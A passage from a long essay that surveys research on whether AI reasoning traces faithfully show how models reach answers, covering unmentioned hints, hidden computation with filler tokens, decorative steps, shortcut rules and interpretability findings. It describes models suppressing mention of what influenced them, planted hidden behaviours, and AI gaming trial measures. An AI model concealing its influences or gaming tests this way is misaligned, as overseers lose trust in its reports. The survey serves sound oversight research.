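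Models acknowledged the hint in 39.7% (ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash) to 89.9% (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale) of these cases. They mentioned hints based on the user's opinion only 53.9% of the time. Young reports that *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025), which introduced these six kinds of hint, found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

The newer figures look better but are hard to compare with the older ones, because researchers have to decide what counts as a mention. When Young applied three classification methods to the same cases, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. Rates vary much more than that between models, so the models probably do differ. Young found that a model's training method predicted its rate better than its size did.

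A simple keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the traces but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young suggests that the models recognize the hint's influence but suppress any mention of it in their answers. Or they may leave it out because final answers are short and nobody asked for a list of influences. Either way, someone who reads only the answer is much less likely to learn about the hint.

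These tests are artificial, but *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks for the same fault without planted hints. One sign of this fault is that a model gives the same answer to opposite questions. If it says yes both when asked whether A is larger than B and when asked whether B is larger than A, with a different argument each time, something other than the arguments probably led to the yes. Reasoning models did better than ordinary ones but were still not entirely faithful.

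All these methods detect only some failures. A trace that mentions the hint may be misleading about everything else.

### Dots instead of words

In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) found a task on which replacing the words of a trace with meaningless symbols didn't remove the benefit, as it should if the words describe the work that produces the answer. They trained a very small language model, with 34 million weights, to determine whether any three items in a list, each made up of digits, add up to zero in every position, counting only the last digit of each sum. With 12 items on the list, models that had to answer at once were right 66% of the time, which was close to chance. A model that first produced a row of dots was right every time.

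The dots helped because each one gave the model another place to do part of the calculation. It could add a different pair of items at each dot, and a later stage could check whether a third item completed any of these sums. Pfau and colleagues confirmed that the model was using the dots by freezing most of it and retraining only its last stage to answer with fewer of them. Accuracy rose with the number of dots, reaching 98% with about 60% of the original number.

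This trick works only for calculations that the model can do in parallel, such as adding many separate pairs, because a dot can't record a result for the next step to start from, as a written number can. The model also needed training examples that showed it a suitable way to divide up the work. Commercial models of the time, such as Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, did no better with dots on common tests.

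Larger models have since begun to benefit from filler tokens without special training. In *Reading Between the Dots* (2026), dots raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 61% to 70% on questions that required it to find a fact and then the position of a letter. A row of counting tokens before the answer raised Kimi K2's accuracy on adding two facts from 27.3% to 35.6%. These gains are modest, but they show that large models can do useful work that their visible text doesn't describe. If models get better at this, even a complete trace will show less of how they reach their answers.

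### Traces from the wrong maze

Valmeekam and colleagues, a group led by Subbarao Kambhampati at Arizona State University, went further and trained models on traces that belonged to other problems. The task was to find a path through a maze on a 30-by-30 grid. A*, a standard search algorithm, solved 500,000 mazes, and the trace for each maze listed every square the algorithm considered. One model, with about 380 million weights, learned to write out the trace for a maze and then the path. Another learned from the same mazes and paths, but with the traces shuffled so that each one described a different maze. A third learned to write only the path.

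| What the model learned to write before the path | Right on the same type of maze | Right on cave-like mazes |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.0% | 0.1% |
| The search record for this maze | 79.9% | 0.0% |
| The search record for another maze | 83.3% | 11.7% |

Irrelevant records helped as much as correct ones. In a second set of models, trained on a different type of maze, those trained with shuffled records got 89.1% right, compared with 56.2% for those trained with correct records. Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that the benefit of a record doesn't depend on its meaning, and they report largely similar results from training an existing model with 8 billion weights.

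Valmeekam and colleagues also used a program to check whether each written search was valid. When the model trained on correct records found a path through a familiar type of maze, its search was valid 97.7% of the time. This fell to 51.8% on mazes that needed a longer search than any in training, where the model found a path only 16.2% of the time. The researchers emphasize that a right answer doesn't guarantee a valid trace. Right answers rarely followed invalid traces on familiar mazes, but they often did under changed conditions, where a reader would most want to rely on the link between answer and trace.

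In the second set of models, further training that rewarded only correct paths raised the accuracy of those with correct training records from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of their right answers that came with a valid search fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. This method is a small version of the training that produces commercial reasoning models, and the result shows that answers can improve while traces get worse.

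The shuffled records show that a model can do well without meaningful traces, but a model trained on meaningful traces may still use them. To find out whether it does, researchers have to change a trace and see whether the answer changes.

### Steps that make no difference

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, ran such a test on reasoning models at full size. They took a step in a trace, slightly changed the numbers in it, stopped the model there and measured how confident it was in its original final answer. They did this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps changed too. A step's score is the average size of the two effects:

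score = ½ × (|effect with earlier steps intact| + |effect with earlier steps changed|).

Suppose changing a step lowers the model's confidence from 90% to 80% in the first case and from 40% to 20% in the second. The effects are 0.10 and 0.20, so the score is their average, 0.15. Zhao and colleagues call a step "decorative" if its score is 0.005 or less, meaning that changing it shifts the confidence by an average of half a percentage point or less.

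On a standard set of maths problems, nearly 60% of the steps written by Qwen3.6-35B were decorative, compared with about 35% for the much larger Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. Some of these steps looked like the model checking its own work. In one example, the researchers introduced errors into the earlier steps but left a correct check in place, and the model did not use the check and gave the wrong answer.

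We should be careful about calling all these steps fake, because the test measures confidence right after a step and can miss an early step that matters only because later ones build on it. A check that confirms a right answer may also have little effect because there was nothing to correct. Zhao and colleagues describe their score as approximate, and they studied mainly mathematics. But when they removed the lowest-scoring half of the steps, the models did almost as well, while removing the highest-scoring steps quickly reduced accuracy. This suggests that large parts of these traces affect the answer and other large parts can be removed with little loss of accuracy, but a reader can't easily tell them apart.

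### The Apple puzzles

Unfaithful traces would matter less if the models used sound methods but described them badly. A sound method should still work when a problem gets longer. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a study from Apple, tested this with four kinds of puzzle. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so five disks need 31 moves, eight need 255 and ten need 1,023.

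Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the five-disk puzzle almost every time but began to fail at about eight disks. The accuracy of every reasoning model in the study eventually fell to almost zero on every kind of puzzle. Near that point the models also started to write shorter traces, although they usually had plenty of room left. Giving a model the algorithm, so that it only had to carry out the steps, didn't help.

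Critics objected to the design. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) points out that some larger versions of River Crossing, a puzzle in which pairs of people have to cross a river in a small boat, had no solution. This is a flaw, but it doesn't explain why Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed the version with three pairs, which can be solved in 11 moves, or why models failed at the Tower of Hanoi.

Another objection is that writing out hundreds of moves tests a model's ability to produce long output more than its understanding. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reports a preliminary test in which several models wrote a short program that solves the puzzle for 15 disks. This result is weak evidence of understanding, because the program is a textbook exercise that a model could have memorized. But it does show that asking for every move can hide a model's ability to solve the puzzle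 in another way.

*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) offers a more interesting explanation, that small random errors add up, as they can in any task with many steps. A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time completes the five-disk puzzle without an error 97% of the time, the eight-disk puzzle 77% of the time and the ten-disk puzzle 36% of the time. For 12 disks, which need 4,095 moves, it succeeds less than 2% of the time, so a constant, very low error rate can produce what looks like a sudden collapse. The researchers asked models for the first part of a ten-disk solution, with the disks' labels shuffled to rule out memorized answers, and the loss of accuracy fitted their formula.

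However, a constant error rate doesn't fit everything Shojaee and colleagues found. If the rate were constant, the first mistake would come at about the same move with ten disks as with twelve. In one comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks but went wrong before move 50 with twelve. Even if the errors are random slips, they matter to anyone who needs the whole list of moves. Tal Linzen, a researcher at New York University and Google, told Quanta Magazine that people want an AI system to apply an algorithm reliably, whether or not they call it reasoning.

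Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI called the Apple results "wrong". He attributed them to a quirk in the training of models that are now obsolete and said that models from GPT-5.5 onwards don't have the problem. He may well be right about those puzzles, but there appears to be no published rerun on GPT-5.5 or a later model. The closest is *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026), which tested models up to GPT-5 Pro on nine kinds of puzzle and again describes a sharp collapse as the puzzles get longer. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) found the same in two leading models on problems with many dependent steps, but the collapse largely went away when the models could write and run code. Many AI agents can now do this, so their users may never meet the problem, though it would still matter for tasks that nobody can turn into a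 program.

### Right answers from unintended rules

A model can also get an answer right by using a rule that won't carry over to the next case. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues, including Melanie Mitchell (2025), tested models for such rules on ConceptARC, a set of 480 puzzles about simple ideas such as "inside and outside" or "same and different". Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a change, which the solver has to work out and apply to a new grid. The researchers asked each model for its rule as well as the finished grid.

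OpenAI's o3 got 77.1% of the grids right, compared with 73.0% for people. But the models' rules captured the intended idea considerably less often than people's did. In one puzzle, the answer was the colour in the middle of the grid. Claude Sonnet 4 got it right with a rule that sorted the least frequent colours by their arbitrary code numbers and picked the second smallest. That rule correctly picks 5 from a row of colours 2, 5 and 8, but it also picks 5 from a row of 5, 2 and 8, where the middle colour is 2.

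The X-ray program that used the scanner's mark failed in the same way, except that this model had written its shortcut down. The stated rule matched the grid in more than 90% of the cases the researchers examined, so these rules seem to be a better guide to the models' answers than many traces are. But the models gave the rules as part of their answers, and a rule can match a grid without describing the mechanism that produced it.

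The comparison with people isn't quite even, because the people saw pictures while the models got the grids as numbers. When o3 was given pictures, it was right only 5.6% of the time, or 29.2% when it could also run code. Yet many of the rules models gave for the pictures were the intended ones, even when the grids they produced were wrong. A score can therefore make a model look better or worse at a kind of reasoning than it is.

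These models date from 2025. In the follow-up *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) created 1,600 new puzzles with ten test grids each and tried them on more recent models with public weights. The best of these got 63.5% of the grids right, but no model got all ten right on more than 24% of the puzzles. A model that had found the right rule and could apply it reliably would get all ten. A model that misses some may have found a wrong rule or made mistakes applying the right one, and the score alone doesn't show which.

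Mondorf and colleagues also looked at how the models represent the puzzles internally. Puzzles involving the same operation, such as moving or recolouring objects, had similar representations even when their rules and scenes differed a good deal. This suggests that the models form some general ideas, though not the ones the puzzle makers had in mind, such as "inside and outside". It doesn't show how much the models use these ideas to get their answers.

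### Approximate retrieval and its rivals

Kambhampati's explanation is that reasoning models do "approximate retrieval". Their training data contain an enormous number of worked solutions, and he hypothesizes that a model puts together pieces that resemble those solutions rather than carrying out a general method. He places this between pattern matching and reasoning, but closer to pattern matching. On this view, the trace helps by adding text that makes a good answer more likely to come next. He compares this to mumbling to yourself to jog your memory, where the words hardly matter.

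This fits both the shuffled mazes and an odd result in the Apple study. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make about 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi but went wrong after about four in River Crossing, even in versions with a short solution. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web, so the models may have seen few examples.

A rival explanation is that the trace stores intermediate results. *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) compares parts of a trace to the variables in which a program stores values. When the researchers cut the traces for multiplication and similar tasks down to numbers and symbols, it made little difference. *State over Tokens* (2025) proposes more generally that we regard a trace as the stored state of a calculation, not as an English account of it. A word in the trace might then serve a purpose that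 has little to do with its ordinary meaning.

The two explanations lead to different predictions. If a trace serves as memory, changing an important number in it should change the answer, as it did for the high-scoring steps that Zhao and colleagues found. A different but equally familiar text should work about as well if the trace only cues the model, as it did for the mazes. Each explanation may hold for different tasks, or for different steps in the same trace. As the experiments with dots suggest, some of the benefit may also come simply from having more places to calculate.

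Bubeck defends the most literal reading, on which the model reasons "like a human would". The evidence is against the whole trace being a faithful record, but it doesn't rule out that models sometimes do what they write, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did with the square root. Kambhampati's group argues in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025) that researchers shouldn't assume a trace shows thinking because it contains words like "aha", or that a longer trace shows more effort. Their maze experiments support the second point, since trace length had almost no relation to the difficulty of the search on an unfamiliar type of maze.

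### Solved problems in mathematics

In May 2026 a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI solved the unit distance problem of how many pairs of *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. AI models have solved many other open problems since. These results rule out the crudest version of the retrieval hypothesis, because the training data couldn't have contained solutions to open problems.

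Kambhampati's own version is harder to test because he allows models to combine pieces of known solutions in new ways, much as mathematicians do. To make the hypothesis a real alternative to reasoning, he would have to say how different a new proof must be from earlier ones before retrieval no longer explains it. For now, the hypothesis is more useful as a warning that a model's success may depend on how familiar the steps are, even when the problem is new.

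The proofs also don't show that the earlier experiments were wrong. A new proof may depend on a few good ideas, while the Tower of Hanoi requires hundreds of exact moves in a row, and a model can be strong at one and weak at the other. The experiments do have limits, though. The clearest demonstrations that a trace's meaning can be irrelevant come from very small models trained on a single task, and the Apple and Santa Fe experiments tested leading models that are now out of date. The evidence of unmentioned hints and decorative steps is harder to dismiss, because some of it comes from large models from late 2025 and 2026. But none of these studies examined the model that solved the unit distance problem, and outsiders can't run the tests on its trace because OpenAI published only a summary, which two human experts rewrote with the help of another model.

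This hardly matters for the proof itself. A proof contains the reasons for accepting its conclusion, and mathematicians can check them without knowing how the model found the proof (see the discussion of checking individual answers). A diagnosis is different. Suppose a reasoning model looks at an X-ray from hospital A and concludes from the scanner's mark that the patient has pneumonia, but writes a trace about cloudy patches in the lungs. If the patches are there, the doctor can confirm every sentence of the trace and still not learn that the model will fail at hospital B.

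## What knowledge of the mechanism adds to a record

The doctor at hospital A needs to know whether the X-ray program goes by the lungs or by the scanner's mark. Its results there can't tell her, and neither can a trace that mentions only the lungs. Suppose researchers can examine the program's inner workings instead. Bayes' rule gives the effect of any new evidence on the odds that the program uses the real rule and not the shortcut:

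new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if it uses the rule ÷ chance of the evidence if it uses the shortcut).

If both hypotheses predict the same results in every condition tested, the fraction is 1 for each result, so someone who starts with even odds will still have even odds after a million X-rays.

Now suppose the researchers' method indicates the real rule 80% of the time when the program uses the rule, and 20% of the time when the program uses the shortcut. If the method indicates the rule, that result is 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4 times as likely with the rule as with the shortcut, so the odds in favor of the rule go from 50:50 to 80:20. Assume, for simplicity, that the rule never fails at a new hospital and the shortcut fails half the time. The expected error rate there then falls from 0.5 × 50% = 25% to 0.2 × 50% = 10%.

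The program itself is no better than before. If the method had indicated the shortcut, the expected error rate would have risen to 40% instead of falling to 10%. The two outcomes were equally likely beforehand, so the expected error rate was 25% before the method was applied. The hospital gains only if it acts on what it learns, for example by rejecting a program that seems to use the shortcut.

Testing the program in the new conditions is often a better way to find out. A program that uses the shortcut has a one-in-four chance of getting two X-rays from hospital B right, so two right answers there also shift the odds to 80:20. Ten right answers shift them to about 1,000 to 1. Knowing the mechanism is most useful when nobody can run such a test because the new conditions are rare, dangerous or still in the future.

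### Finding and repairing faults

*Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (Oh and Jin, 2026) describes how DeGrave, Janizek and Lee used an examination of this kind in 2021 to find a shortcut in networks they had trained to detect Covid-19 from chest X-rays. The networks did well on X-rays held back from training. But maps of the areas that influenced their outputs highlighted the edges of the pictures and the markers that show the body's left or right side, as well as the lungs.

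A map like this could be wrong, as Durán and Jongsma warned, so the researchers tested it. They swapped the markers between a positive and a negative X-ray, and the output changed far more than when they swapped a random patch of the same size. The markers predicted the diagnosis because the positive and negative X-rays came from different sources. Anyone who knew this could predict that the networks would do worse on X-rays from elsewhere. At new hospitals, the networks' performance fell by about half.

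Some faults are harder to find by testing because they appear only after a particular trigger, such as an odd phrase in the user's request. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes work on language models in which researchers had planted hidden behaviours. Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron, a unit that computes a single number, before and after the training that planted the behaviour. The neurons that had changed helped an auditor find the behaviour. Because the researchers knew what they had planted, they could check whether the auditor was right.

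The same neurons can be used for repairs. Shone and Dunlap steered a model's behaviour by adding a neuron's usual output to the model's calculation, and this worked about as well as methods that need special training. But neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than ordinary classifiers, which are trained on labelled examples and need no account of the mechanism.

Looking inside a model can also reveal that a repair hasn't worked. Developers sometimes train a model to "unlearn" hazardous knowledge, such as how to carry out cyberattacks, and then check that it fails questions on the subject. Shone and Dunlap found that most of the unlearning methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. If so, an unusual request might bring it back, even if the model has failed such questions many times.

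### Proofs about very small models

Researchers have used knowledge of the mechanism in very small models to prove a guarantee about their performance. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues trained 151 copies of a network with about 8,300 weights to pick the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. On average, the copies got 99.92% of the 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible lists right.

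The researchers worked out how the network does this. It gives each number on the list a share of what is called attention. Larger numbers get more, and on average a number gets about 3.4 times as much as a number smaller by one. The network then copies whatever received the attention. On the list 12, 50, 31, 7, nearly all the attention goes to 50, so the answer is 50.

They then proved that the network gets at least a certain share of all possible lists right. One way to prove this is to run every list through the network, which requires no understanding of it. But each extra number multiplies the number of lists by 64, and the researchers could feasibly check lists of at most four numbers this way. Knowledge of the mechanism makes shorter proofs possible by letting them cover many lists at once. For instance, the order of the numbers hardly affects the answer, and one proof has to cover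 only lists with at most three different numbers.

| Method of proof | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Run every list | about 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Treat the network's three main paths separately and use lists with at most three different numbers | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use more of the mechanism | about 2 million | 70.2% |

The networks are the same in all three rows, so the last proof guarantees far less than they achieve. A proof has to cover the worst case for anything it leaves unexplained. If twenty unexplained parts each push the result up or down by 1, and the pushes are unrelated, they mostly cancel out and typically add up to 4 or 5, but the proof has to allow for all twenty pushing the wrong way, a total of 20. Gross and colleagues call this build-up of small errors a key challenge for the method, and it is likely to be worse in larger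 models, which have many more parts.

With this method, a mistaken explanation can't lead to a false guarantee, because the calculation gives a valid lower bound for any network of this type, whether or not the researchers have understood it. A poor explanation only makes the bound weak. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore treats compact proofs, including later work by Wu and colleagues and by Jaburi and colleagues, as a way to grade explanations. An accurate explanation should give a tight bound, and a simple one should give a short proof.

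The size of the network is one obstacle to proving the same thing about an X-ray program. Another is that nobody can write down a definition of pneumonia that settles the right answer for every possible X-ray, whereas Gross and colleagues could specify exactly every possible input, its probability and its right answer.

Researchers at the Alignment Research Center hope to get useful estimates where proofs are out of reach. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes a plan to follow a model's training, detect structure as it forms, and use that structure to estimate how often the model will fail catastrophically. By the rule of three, a developer needs about three million trials without a failure to show that the failure rate is below one in a million. Winer wants an estimate that doesn't depend on seeing a failure. Unlike a proof, an estimate also needn't assume the worst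 about every unexplained part of the model. But the plan is still a hope. It also requires a description of the inputs the model will receive, so a change in those inputs could make the estimate wrong too.

### Accurate orbits and a wrong law of force

A model can predict very well without having learned the law that produced the data. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) simulated planets orbiting suns according to Newton's laws and trained a network to predict the planets' positions. Its predictions were accurate even for solar systems that were not in its training data.

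They then trained it a little further, on a small set of examples, to predict the force of gravity on a planet. Under Newton's law, this force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them, so a planet twice as far away is pulled with a quarter of the force. If the network had been using this law to predict orbits, a few examples should have been enough for it to get the forces right. But it predicted them poorly. When the researchers looked for a formula that fitted its predictions, they got a nonsensical law of gravity, and a different one for each portion of the data.

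This was one use of a more general test, which Vafa and colleagues call an inductive bias probe. They train a model on many small invented data sets and look at what it predicts for the cases left out. In the board game Othello, for example, different sequences of moves can lead to the same position. Suppose the researchers label each position 0 or 1 at random, show the model the labels for a few sequences, and have it predict the rest. A model that keeps track of the board should give the same label to two sequences that end in the same position. It should also often give different labels to sequences that end in different positions, or a model could pass by always answering 0. The models they tested did poorly and tended to group positions by which moves were legal next, which is close to what their original training had rewarded.

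The orbit experiment is good evidence that accurate predictions of orbits don't guarantee accurate answers to other questions about planets. It is much weaker evidence that the orbit predictions themselves will go wrong. The simulation left out the pull of the planets on each other, so each planet followed the kind of simple curve that Kepler described geometrically, very precisely, decades before Newton explained it by a force. A network could in principle predict such paths without representing forces. We would expect such a network to fail if the planets were heavy enough to disturb each other's orbits, but a network that had learned Newton's law only for a planet and its sun might fail there too.

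The probe also gives only indirect evidence about the mechanism, because it tests a model's behaviour after further training has changed its weights. The original model might contain information about forces that a small amount of extra training failed to bring out. Vafa and colleagues chose not to simply read the network's internal activity because researchers can often extract several descriptions of a situation from the same activity and can't tell which of them the model uses. In earlier work on Othello, the results depended on whether researchers described the board by the colours of the pieces or by whose turn it was. The probe avoids this problem because it depends only on whether two positions are the same. It also has some practical value, because models that did better on it did better when the researchers trained them for new tasks that depended on the same underlying facts.

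### When explanations mislead

The 80% and 20% in the calculation about the X-ray program were invented. For a real program, the hospital would have to know how often its method indicates the rule when the program is using a shortcut. If the method indicates the rule 80% of the time whether the program uses the rule or a shortcut, it can't help the hospital tell which one the program uses, even if its pictures look convincing.

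This is hard to find out because researchers usually have no correct explanation to check theirs against, as Schuster and Boge point out in *How can we trust opaque systems?* (2025). Many methods use only a model's inputs and outputs to build a simpler approximation of it, which may work differently. The model's own account can be wrong too, as with Claude 3.5 Haiku's description of how it adds. Schuster and Boge recommend comparing several methods, but warn that the methods may agree and all be wrong, so they also want each method to give consistent explanations in relevantly similar cases.

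Agreement between two methods is weaker evidence when they share mistakes. If two methods of the quality assumed above both indicate the rule, and their mistakes are independent, the odds rise to 16:1 and the expected error rate at the new hospital falls to about 3%. If the second method always makes the same mistakes as the first, the odds stay at 4:1 and the expected error rate at 10%.

The only completely faithful explanation of a model is the whole model, which is too complicated for anyone to follow, so even a simpler explanation with no mistakes leaves something out. One popular simplification is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that translates a model's internal activity into a list of recognizable features. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated how much the best autoencoders of the time left out. When researchers replaced the activity at one point in a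 language model with the autoencoder's version, the model usually predicted text only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. An explanation with gaps this large may still reveal an obvious shortcut, but the cause of a failure that happens once in 10,000 cases could easily be in the missing part.

Oh and Jin argue that even a perfectly faithful explanation of a reliable model can be wrong about the world. In the Covid-19 networks, the maps highlighted the markers and the lungs in the same way. The researchers knew that the markers were a shortcut because they knew where the X-rays came from and what radiologists look for, neither of which was in the maps.

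Oh and Jin's second case is a shortcut that works everywhere anyone can test. If sick patients lay on the X-ray table differently from healthy ones at every hospital in a study, a program that relied on posture would get the same results as one that relied on the disease. The Covid-19 data may contain a real example, since the patients' position had the same relation to the diagnosis in both of the study's data sets. A sick patient who lay like a healthy one would show which program a hospital had, but no such patient turns up. Researchers would have to alter an image or find a ward where staff position everyone alike, and they wouldn't think to do either unless they already suspected posture.

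A faithful explanation is very useful here because it would give them reason to suspect posture, but they would still need enough medical knowledge to recognize that posture isn't a sign of the disease. So the examination in our calculation has two parts: finding out what cue the program uses, and judging whether that cue is what makes the answer right. Mistakes in either part make the 80% and 20% worse. Doctors have often been wrong about the second part because they trusted treatments on the basis of mechanisms that only sounded plausible.

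In the third case, the model is right about every possible input but works differently from the thing it predicts. Say a bricklayer builds a wall with one brick in the top row, two in the next and so on, and a program calculates the number of bricks in *n* rows as *n*(*n* + 1) ÷ 2. For ten rows it gives 55, which is correct. A faithful explanation of the program is that it multiplies two numbers and halves the result, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the bricklayer did the same. People judge whether a model is reliable by comparing its outputs with the facts, and whether an explanation is faithful by comparing it with the model. Neither comparison shows whether the model works in the same way as the thing it predicts. Developers could build the right structure into a model, but Oh and Jin reply that the structure would then come from what the developers already knew.

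This seems right, and it is a serious problem for scientists who want to learn how nature works by studying the mechanism of a successful model. The mechanism can give them hypotheses, but they have to test those on nature. Someone who wants only correct answers need not worry about the third case, since the brick program will never give a wrong total. The second case should worry everyone, because people's posture on an X-ray table can change while the disease stays the same.

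### Are neural networks easier to understand than people thought?

How much of this is possible for large models depends partly on whether researchers can say what the parts of a network do. For years, many of them thought single neurons were too muddled to describe. A well-known neuron in InceptionV1, an early image model, responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation, called superposition, was that when a network has more concepts to represent than neurons, unrelated concepts share neurons. Researchers developed sparse autoencoders to try to separate these concepts.

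Nick Cammarata, who had helped to establish this view, argued in October 2026 that it was mostly mistaken. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay for the AI startup Goodfire, he blames the muddle in InceptionV1 on flaws in its design and on weak tools. When he first studied the model, he could interpret almost none of the neurons in its last layer. After ordinary improvements to the design, with no change in the model's size or training data, he could easily interpret 99–100% of them. He also studied Qwen3-32B, a language model with public weights. A neuron's output can be positive or negative, and each direction is a "neuron pole". He estimated that about 90% of the model's poles have one main job and another 7% or so have two related jobs. He doesn't yet understand the remaining 2–4%.

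Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns against relying on the 90%. The figure depends on how much weak activity one counts and what one considers a single job. For example, one neuron responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, and these could be one topic or several.

*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes a divided reaction to the essay. One researcher called it a major moment in scientific history, while Chris Potts of Stanford University said it was little more than a hunch. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found it interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings. Cammarata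 agreed that some people had taken his claims too far and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

Cammarata's 90% and Hilton's 0.01% conflict less than they appear to, because Cammarata was counting neurons whose function he could describe, while Hilton was talking about the workings of the whole model. A mechanic could describe every part of an engine well and still not know how the parts work together. To predict an AI model's mistakes, we need to know how its neurons work together.

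*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper that Cammarata co-wrote, was published in November and gives more detailed evidence from one language model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The researchers had AI agents write a short description of what makes each neuron they studied fire, meaning produce a strong output. Another model could use the description to tell text that made the neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy. That is a fairly easy test, because random text usually has nothing to do with the neuron's subject. In a harder test, the researchers switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activity with activity predicted from the description, which undid 73% of the repairable damage. Tigges and colleagues say that some neurons do have several unrelated jobs.

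Shone and Dunlap, who did this work at Anthropic, reached similar conclusions by looking at what neurons contribute to the output. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), they describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B that responds to two unrelated subjects, the fourth Gospel and the password-cracking program John the Ripper, but adds the name John for both. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in only about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. However, they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, so even a simple fact doesn't have a single place where one could check or correct it.

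The number of neurons is a problem in itself. Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activity they were studying, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, allowed the same rise in error and measured how many neurons 23 open models needed for each token. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. If this trend continues, anyone who wants to follow how a larger model produces a single word will have more neurons to examine, even if each one is easy to understand. The figure from Tigges and colleagues also left out a component of the model that is always active. With that included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under their rule, compared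 with the published 7.8%.

These descriptions may also be unreliable for predicting failures. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, recalls that researchers took up this work partly to anticipate what models will do in unexpected situations. But a description of when a neuron fires is itself inferred from a record, usually of the neuron's activity on ordinary text, and may fail on very different text. Tigges and colleagues have some evidence against this worry. They used the descriptions to write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of ten billion tokens. This shows that a description can work beyond the text it came from, though text written to suit the description isn't the same as an unforeseen situation.

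These studies all used models with public weights. Cammarata reports similar results for some with trillions of weights, such as Kimi K3, and testingthewaters thinks it reasonable to expect at least part of the work to carry over to the leading companies' own models. Outsiders can't check, because they have no access to those models' neurons. The companies can examine their own models, but no published account of a leading model appears complete enough to predict how often it will fail in untested conditions. For now, a hospital that buys a diagnosis from such a model can learn about the model's mechanism only from what the company chooses to publish.

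## What medicine shows about unexplained treatments

Doctors have long prescribed many drugs whose mechanism nobody fully understands, and they depend on clinical trials to find out which ones help. In October 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao asked whether a successful trial would be enough for a treatment designed by AI.

### A cancer treatment that nobody understands

In *Verification Is Not Knowledge*, the computer scientist Jessica Hullman (2026) recounts a thought experiment from a lecture on how AI is changing mathematics, which Tao (2026) introduces in *Math 2.0*. An AI system produces a cancer treatment that has a formal certificate of correctness and has passed a phase 3 trial, the kind of large trial that regulators usually require before they approve a drug. No human understands how the AI found the treatment. The question is how comfortable people would be taking it.

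Critics answered that a patient with stage 4 cancer would take the unexplained treatment, and they are surely right about that patient. Someone who expects to die within a year has little to lose from a side effect that appears after ten years. A healthy person offered an unexplained pill to prevent cancer has much more to lose, so the same certificate and trial might not be enough.

Hullman replies that the AI may have passed the trial by exploiting a weakness in it. Tao raised the same worry more generally before a US congressional committee in December. *Testimony of Dr. Terence Tao* (Tao, 2026) warns that AI tools have already gamed the measures people set for them, and that tests protecting against human error or fraud "may be grossly inadequate" for a highly capable model.

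Cancer researchers often measure how long a tumour takes to grow on a scan, because waiting for deaths takes longer, but scans can be misleading. The drug bevacizumab makes blood vessels less leaky, so less of the dye used in brain scans seeps into a tumour, and the tumour can look smaller than it is. In two large trials published in 2014, patients with an aggressive brain cancer who took bevacizumab went three to four months longer before their disease appeared to get worse, but they didn't live longer. Nobody designed the drug to improve scans, but an AI system that searched millions of molecules for the best scan results would favour any molecule with this effect, whether or not it helped patients.

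The worry is therefore much weaker if the trial counts deaths from any cause. A treatment can hardly do well on that measure without keeping patients alive, provided the researchers count honestly, though it might still do harm after the trial ends. The formal certificate doesn't help much with either problem. It proves that a conclusion follows from assumptions, presumably a mathematical model of the tumour and the body, so it can't rule out liver damage if the model leaves out the liver.

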